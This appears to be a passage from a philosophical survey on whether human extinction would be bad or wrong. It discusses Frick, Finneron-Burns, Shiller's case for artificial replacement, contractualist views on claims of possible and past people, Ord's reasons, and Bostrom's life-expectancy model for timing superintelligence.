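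Frick can avoid the revised slogan if the value belongs to humanity as a continuing whole, because new people would keep a valuable thing in existence rather than simply add instances of rationality. He can also prefer the utopia, since he wants humanity to flourish. But he would need to explain what humanity's flourishing involves besides its members having good lives. Otherwise his preference for the utopia over the dystopia would rest on welfare.

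### What has to survive?

On the dictionary definition, humanity is all living human beings, and it ends when the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies. Frick thinks more matters than the survival of the species. He imagines people living like mayflies, in separate generations that each start from scratch without knowing an earlier one existed. The species would survive, but he thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would be gone. R. Jay Wallace, discussing Scheffler in the journal *Inquiry*, likewise argues that the humanity people love is a species that has historically sustained a complex set of cultural and personal meanings.

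Finneron-Burns adds three cases in which humans survive but humanity arguably does not:

- **Last Man Standing.** A catastrophe leaves so few people that they can barely feed themselves and will never rebuild the population.
- **The Stupid Virus.** An infection removes everyone's ability to reason, and with it art, science and complex language.
- **Hell on Earth.** Everyone leads a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government.

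She concludes that humanity has ended in all three, and proposes that "humanity" means human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. Since this is only an account of when humanity has ended, she can accept it and still deny that the loss of humanity makes extinction wrong.

It is doubtful that flourishing belongs in Finneron-Burns's definition of humanity. If a world tyranny fell after two centuries and people flourished again, her definition would seem to imply that humanity had gone extinct and come back. It seems more natural to say that humanity survived in a terrible state. When discussing Frick, she herself notes that flourishing might be what gives humanity its value without being part of what humanity is.

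The answers separate clearly when applied to AI successors that flourish after humans have died out, as in case C:

| What has to survive | Mayfly generations | The Stupid Virus | AI successors (case C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The biological species | Survives | Survives | Lost |
| A continuing history and culture | Lost | Lost | Survives if the successors carry it on |
| Capacities for reason, art and science | Survive | Lost | Survive |
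| Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Finneron-Burns points out that some prominent writers on existential risk define humanity broadly enough to include such successors. Nick Bostrom uses the word to mean "Earth-originating intelligent life", and Toby Ord would extend it to any new moral agents that humans create, so on either definition humanity could survive after all human beings have died.

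Frick's position is less clear, because machines could have every capacity on his list. If the capacities themselves have final value, case C might lose nothing important. But they may only explain why this particular species and its history are valuable. A cathedral can be valuable because it is beautiful, but an equally beautiful replacement would still be a different building. Frick mentions cultural traditions and relationships between parents and children as part of what we value in humanity, which fits this second reading better. On that reading, successors might continue something human, as medieval Europe continued something Roman, and people could reasonably disagree about how much had survived.

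### The case for making way

Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a 2017 paper, argues that we should bring about case C deliberately. His argument has four steps:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, but lack our cruelty, irrational desires and physical decline.
2. Their lives could be much better than ours and use resources more efficiently.
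3. If we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively little cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. So we should let the human race end and devote the planet's resources to artificial creatures.

Shiller rejects force and suicide, and would not bar anyone from having children. Under his proposal, humans would have smaller and smaller families, or a single generation would have artificial offspring instead of biological children. (An AI that killed people to take their place would raise the separate question of what risks anyone may impose on the living.) Shiller calls replacement "the good and decent thing" to do, but does not claim it is obligatory. He sees no reason why the last humans must despair, since they would have their artificial offspring for company. Scheffler is less confident that nonhuman successors could console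 us.

Shiller defends the third step, on which much of the argument depends, by comparing it with a principle that most people accept, that we shouldn't gain a little by doing far greater harm to future generations. Heavy pollution is wrong even though it changes who will be born, and its victims would not have existed without it. In such cases, "lowering" well-being can only mean choosing a future with less of it. He argues that if we must avoid the worse future, we should also choose the better one. He adds that if benefits to future people counted for nothing, almost any policy would be impermissible because of the harms it causes.

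Defenders of the intuition of neutrality can answer the second argument as they answered Benatar, by saying that happy lives can offset harms even if there is no duty to create them. The first argument is harder for them to answer. If it matters how well off future people will be, whoever they are, it isn't obvious why this should stop mattering when some of those who might exist are machines.

Totalists don't have this difficulty with the third step, but they do need the first, because machines without welfare would add nothing to the total, however much science they did. Shiller assumes that the machines would be conscious and calls this perhaps his most controversial assumption. He also thinks it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether they were.

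Doubt about whether AI successors would have welfare doesn't by itself rule out replacement. Suppose their future would be worth ten times as much as the human one if they have welfare, and nothing if they don't. A totalist who maximises expected value would favour replacement whenever the probability that they have welfare is above 10%. If their future would be worth a hundred times as much, the threshold would fall to 1%. The chance that the successors would suffer raises these thresholds. Because extinction is irreversible, even a totalist may do better to wait for stronger evidence.

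Some people outside philosophy also sympathize with replacement, though they seldom say so as explicitly. Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, recounts an interview in which the technology investor Peter Thiel hesitated when asked whether he "would prefer the human race to endure". Thiel eventually answered yes, and his hesitation doesn't show that replacement would be good.

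### Reasons to stay

Shiller compares our attachment to humanity with bias in favour of one's own race or sex. Finneron-Burns suggests a reply that draws on Bernard Williams. It may not matter from the point of view of the universe whether humans or machines write the symphonies, but it matters to *us*, because we feel kinship with our own kind. Similarly, parents who put their own children first needn't think other children are worth less. Kinship might entitle us to refuse to let artificial minds replace us, though not to mistreat them once they existed. It gives less support to her claim that intelligent life continuing without humans is no better than human extinction, since we can mourn humanity and still be glad that someone is there to enjoy the world.

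Cohen's conservatism provides a reason to keep humanity that doesn't depend on kinship. If humanity is valuable, we have some reason to keep it even when we could replace it with something better. But a large gain can outweigh Cohen's bias toward existing valuable things, and Shiller claims that the gain from replacing humanity would be very large.

Wallace raises a doubt about the gain itself. He notes that nearly all meaningful human activities depend on limits that come with our biology, and that without them art or athletics might seem to lose their value. He is discussing genetic enhancement, but his point applies at least as well to machines that never tire or age. Shiller can respond that designers could give artificial creatures whatever limits make a life go best. This would give the successors good lives, but it wouldn't preserve the particular human practices Wallace has in mind.

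Shiller also considers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity. He replies that we could keep a token number of people in small communities, which would probably be enough to preserve the species if doing so has value in itself. Humans would then not die out, so this would no longer be case C. But the suggestion is awkward for Frick, because his argument gives no reason to make any generation large. A few million people with their languages, universities and families intact might be enough to preserve humanity's final value, even if machines took over the rest of the planet. Anyone who finds that future disturbing needs a different objection, perhaps one about how the people who made way for the machines were treated.

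## What extinction would do to present and past people

Frick's argument gives people a reason to keep humanity going even if extinction would wrong nobody. Finneron-Burns asks whom extinction would wrong. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), she answers using contractualism, the theory that T. M. Scanlon set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). It holds that an act is wrong if it is forbidden by any principles that no one could reasonably reject.

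The test is to compare the objections that individuals could raise, on their own behalf, to a principle permitting the act with the objections they could raise to a principle forbidding it. If somebody's objection to permitting the act is stronger than anyone's objection to forbidding it, that person can reasonably reject the principle that permits it, and the act is wrong.

Scanlon doesn't let people add their objections together. In one example, heavy equipment has fallen on a technician at a television station and is giving him painful shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks we must free him however many millions are watching, because no single viewer's disappointment compares with his pain. Scanlon also accepts only personal reasons for rejecting a principle, meaning reasons that rest on an individual's welfare, claims or status. He grants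 that we have reason not to flood the Grand Canyon, apart from anyone's interests, but that reason is impersonal and can't by itself justify rejecting a principle.

### Which losses count

Finneron-Burns considers four things that might make extinction wrong: the lives that would never begin, the loss of rational life and civilisation, the pain and early death of existing people, and the psychological harm to them.

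Finneron-Burns rules out the lives never lived as a reason against extinction because nobody bears that loss. If we follow a principle that lets us not create a certain person, that person never exists and so has no burden to complain of. Borrowing from the philosopher Rivka Weinberg, she adds that existence is a precondition for having interests, not an interest itself. She also warns that if possible people could object to not being created, almost everything we do would be open to objection, since even trivial choices affect who is born later.

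The loss of rational life and civilisation fails the test because it is impersonal. Once everyone has gone, nobody is left to miss the libraries. (If someone destroyed the libraries and left the people, the survivors would have a complaint.)

Pain and early death clearly count as personal reasons against extinction, because anyone can object to a principle that lets others hurt or kill them. Psychological harm also counts, including dread, grief, and the loss of motivation and projects that Scheffler describes. A contractualist can therefore draw on his argument for such a reason.

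Suppose, though, that someone secretly puts a drug in the world's water that painlessly sterilises everyone, and that people somehow remain content. Finneron-Burns thinks this would still be wrong, because people have a claim to control their own bodies and to decide whether to have children, and they could reasonably reject a principle that let a stranger decide for them. She can therefore condemn secretly giving people Glover's infertility drug and still disagree with his verdict on a generation that chooses to take it.

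### When extinction wrongs nobody

It follows that extinction isn't wrong if no agent could have prevented it, because there is no act to judge. It also isn't wrong if everyone it affects freely accepts it, as in case B. Finneron-Burns holds only that such an ending would wrong nobody, and doesn't share Benatar's view that it would be good.

The condition that everyone accepts extinction is hard to meet, because in a real population some people would want grandchildren or fear growing old with no one to look after them. But their objection to letting others stay childless seems much weaker than a woman's objection to being required to bear a child. So the contractualist could probably permit extinction through childlessness even if some people minded, provided that everyone chose for themselves whether to have children.

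Many readers will find this too permissive. Finneron-Burns can reply that very few real extinctions would meet her conditions, because nearly every likely cause would kill people or make them suffer. She also distinguishes between bad and wrong. On her view, the end of humanity might be bad, as the loss of the Grand Canyon would be, without anyone having a complaint about it.

This distinction makes Finneron-Burns's view closer to Frick's than their conclusions suggest. If the last generation would wrong nobody whether or not it had children, impersonal reasons such as Frick's can still affect which it should choose.

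The account has more trouble explaining what is special about case A. Mogensen points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference seems to be that others will outlive them. For Finneron-Burns, killing the last 80 million people in Parfit's comparison would be an immense crime against them, and knowing they were the last might add to their torment. Anyone who accepts Parfit's ranking needs a reason beyond these harms.

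### Can people who never exist have claims?

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, look for that reason in the lives that Finneron-Burns excludes. They start from Parfit's point, in his last paper, that a happy life can be *good for* the person who lives it without being *better for* her than never existing, because if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom things were worse. If we don't create her, we fail to do something that would have been good for someone. Beard and Kaczmarek think contractualists could treat this missed benefit, like a burden, as grounds for objection. The objection would come from the person in the outcome where she exists and is glad to be alive.

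Beard and Kaczmarek's best evidence is the case of the miserable child. Most people think we would wrong a child by creating it if its life would be agony. If so, the interests at stake in coming into existence can matter morally, and it seems arbitrary to count them only when the life is bad. Finneron-Burns answers that only the miserable child can complain, because the happy child we didn't have never exists. Beard and Kaczmarek think this begs the question against them, though they concede that none of their arguments could force an unwilling contractualist to change her mind.

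They do have a good reply to the worry that such claims would make everyday life impossible. A claim to be created could count for less than an existing person's claim to even a much smaller benefit, because the two claims differ in kind.

Even if they are right about all this, the number of possible people would add no weight, because Scanlon compares objections one at a time. The claims of 10<sup>16</sup> possible people are together no stronger than the strongest of them alone. In case B, contractualists would compare one possible person's claim to a good life with one woman's claim to decide whether to become pregnant. If they admitted possible people, they would have a reason against case B, but they still couldn't make the Argument from Additional Lives.

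### Debts to the dead

Unlike the people whom extinction would prevent from being born, past people did exist. In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard grant for the sake of argument that an act is wrong only if it wrongs someone. They then look among our ancestors for people whom a unanimous decision to go extinct would wrong. Many people gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for posterity. If humanity ended now, their sacrifices would achieve less than they might have.

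The argument rests on a transplant case. Jeff is dying of liver disease through no fault of his own. Michael, a stranger, gives him part of his liver, which shortens Michael's life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael by wasting the gift. Kaczmarek and Beard conclude more generally that if someone makes a great sacrifice beyond the call of duty, reasonably judging that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good, the beneficiary wrongs her by failing to promote that good.

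In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns replies that people can betray a trust only if they agreed to it, and that nobody made an agreement with the dead. If I give my neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will start a college fund for their children, and they spend it on a new kitchen, I may be disappointed, but they haven't betrayed me. She also doubts that the interests of the dead could outweigh living people's control over their own bodies.

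Kaczmarek and Beard answer in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* that the neighbours betray a trust but may be justified, because giving up something they badly want might be too much to ask of them. On their view, what we owe a benefactor depends on how much our help would add to the worth of her sacrifice, how much we would have to give up, and how well the duty fits the burdens we are inclined to accept anyway. Nobody can oblige us to make a greater sacrifice than she made herself.

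Finneron-Burns also objects that the argument assumes, without support, that future people benefit from being created. Kaczmarek and Beard reply with the example of gratitude to Stanislav Petrov and Vasili Arkhipov, Soviet officers who helped to avert nuclear war. Many people now alive would never have been born if that war had happened, so they can't be better off than they would otherwise have been. Yet they are grateful, and their gratitude doesn't seem misplaced. Kaczmarek and Beard claim only that good future lives would make Petrov's act more worthwhile. Any complaint would therefore be Petrov's, so they don't need to say that unborn people have claims of their own.

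This argument is ingenious, but it isn't clear that Petrov would have much of a complaint. He helped protect millions of people who were alive in 1983 by treating a warning of incoming missiles as a false alarm, and a later generation's decision to have no children wouldn't undo that. The same goes for most people who died for their country or went hungry for their children. Some would presumably add that the freedom they fought for included the freedom not to have a family. The argument works best for people who acted for the sake of the distant future.

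So Kaczmarek and Beard can say that case B is wrong in one respect, but the limits they place on our obligation to past people may excuse it, because bearing and raising children whom nobody wants is a heavy burden. They also hold that it is always better to make a past sacrifice more worthwhile, however much it has already achieved, which means that no generation could ever fully meet that obligation.

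### Work left undone

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thought it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because some of its long endeavours are incomplete. Knutzen (2023) develops this remark into a theory in *Unfinished Business*. The theory has little to do with Kaczmarek and Beard's account, despite the similar name, and Knutzen is sceptical that debts to past people explain why extinction would be bad.

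Some activities are valuable to continue and others are valuable to complete. Art has no obvious end point, and Knutzen recalls that Picasso reportedly said, after visiting the Lascaux cave, that we had learned nothing in twelve thousand years. Science does have a goal, the systematic understanding of nature, and each generation can get closer to it. Extinction would end this progress before the goal was reached. Knutzen thinks this would be a loss even if reaching the goal made nobody happier, because a future in which people discovered how common intelligent life is in the universe would be more meaningful than one in which they didn't.

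A sceptic might compare this to the pointless exercise of arranging millions of people with lamps into a beautiful pattern visible only from space, where nobody will ever see it. Knutzen answers that people already care about understanding nature and find meaning in contributing to that understanding, so its value is connected to human concerns in a way the pattern isn't. That seems right, although it makes it harder to say how much of the value would remain if everyone stopped caring.

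In case B, Knutzen would regret the unfinished science. This reason against extinction would disappear if humanity had completed all its valuable projects, and Knutzen accepts that other reasons would then be needed. The reason also doesn't depend on which people continue the work. Knutzen writes of human beings doing so, but it is hard to see why AI successors couldn't finish the science instead.

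Because the value of progress is impersonal, it can't make case B wrong by Scanlon's test, though it can help explain why case B would be bad, which Finneron-Burns's distinction allows.

### Ord's many reasons

Instead of choosing among these explanations, Toby Ord collects them. *The Precipice* (2020), his book on risks to humanity's long-term potential, gives the future the largest place. Ord imagines descendants with greater empathy, memory and imagination than ours, who might have billions of years to create new forms of art and thought. He then adds other reasons:

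- We inherited our languages, institutions and knowledge from earlier generations, and can repay them only by passing these things on. We may also have to survive in order to put right the wrongs of the past.
- A civilisation that gambles with its whole future shows a lack of prudence and patience, much like a reckless adolescent.
- If there is no other intelligent life in the universe, humanity may be the only part of it that can understand the rest or act for moral reasons.

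Knutzen objects to the reason about past wrongs, arguing that justice requires our institutions to be fair if humanity continues but gives us no reason to continue. Yet justice may give us some reason, just as a man who owes money has some reason not to die before he has paid it. Still, a debt for past wrongs would be owed mainly to people already alive, so it would give us a reason to continue only until it was paid.

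Ord's approach has the advantage of including arguments that can persuade readers who reject totalism. Someone unsure which moral theory is true also has more reason to worry about extinction if it would be bad according to many theories.

These reasons don't all support the same conclusion, and listing them doesn't tell us how to weigh them. Gratitude and prudence don't become a trillion times stronger when the future might hold a trillion times more people. They may justify taking extinction seriously, but they can't justify treating a one-in-ten-million reduction in risk as worth a billion lives. Only the appeal to future welfare does that, and it has the same problems as totalism. The reasons also diverge in Case B. People who calmly decide to have no children aren't gambling with anything, so they aren't being reckless, but humanity's place in the universe still counts in favour of having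 children.

### Risking everyone's life

We can judge an AI developer who endangers living people without settling the status of unborn people. If a company believes its next system has a 10% chance of killing everyone and builds it anyway, it risks case A, and almost none of the people at risk have agreed to that. Each of them can object to a principle that lets the company do this.

Imposing a risk on people without their consent is not always wrong. Aeroplanes sometimes fall on people who never agreed to the risk, but the danger to any one person is tiny, and banning flights would burden nearly everyone. Contractualists disagree about whether to discount a person's objection by the probability of the harm or to give full weight to the objection of whoever ends up suffering it. On either approach, the company's profits come nowhere near justifying a 10% chance of death. A defender of the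 company needs to show that the people at risk would themselves gain enough to justify it.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that the interests of present people might favor building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, even at some risk of extinction. He adopts a narrow person-affecting view that counts only people alive now, and he measures their interests mostly in years of life, sometimes adjusted for quality. Because some 170,000 people die every day, he compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation for a disease that is otherwise fatal.

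His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400. If *p* is the chance that it kills everyone instead, launching it at once raises life expectancy when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. Most of this tolerance comes from the figure of 1,400. If success added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

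Bostrom then asks how long to wait while safety improves. If the risk today is 50% and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, his formula recommends waiting almost nine years and then launching at a risk of about 32%. Waiting another year would lower the risk by about 1.6 percentage points, but about one in forty of the people waiting would die during that year, and at that point the gain and the loss roughly cancel. More elaborate versions account for risk aversion and for faster safety progress once researchers can study the finished system. Many of these favour finishing the system quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it. Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

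In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that the comparison with surgery leaves out what the patient wants. He argued that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and that a count of life-years misses much of this. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend his narrow stance as the correct one, but thought it worth examining as part of a more complicated ethics.

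The contractualist's related complaint is that Bostrom mostly works with averages, although he acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. A dying patient has a serious objection to a permanent ban, since it might deprive him of his only chance of a cure. But while he may accept a dangerous operation for himself, he can't insist that his neighbours undergo it too.

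If Bostrom's assumptions are right, the neighbours can't base their refusal on life expectancy. Even a twenty-year-old with sixty years ahead of her would gain years on average at any risk of death below about 96%. She can still say that she should decide which gambles to take with her own life, just as the victims of the secret sterilisation should have decided whether to have children. Contractualism gives no exact figure for the risk that others may impose on her, but the risks in Bostrom's examples are far higher than those of living under a flight path.

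A person may also care about what happens after her death. Bostrom notes that his probability of catastrophe could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In his simple model, a 32% chance that everyone dies is therefore no worse than the certain death of 32% of people. But in the second case, most people survive and humanity continues. Someone who values humanity's survival has a reason to prefer that case, even if her own chance of dying is the same in both.
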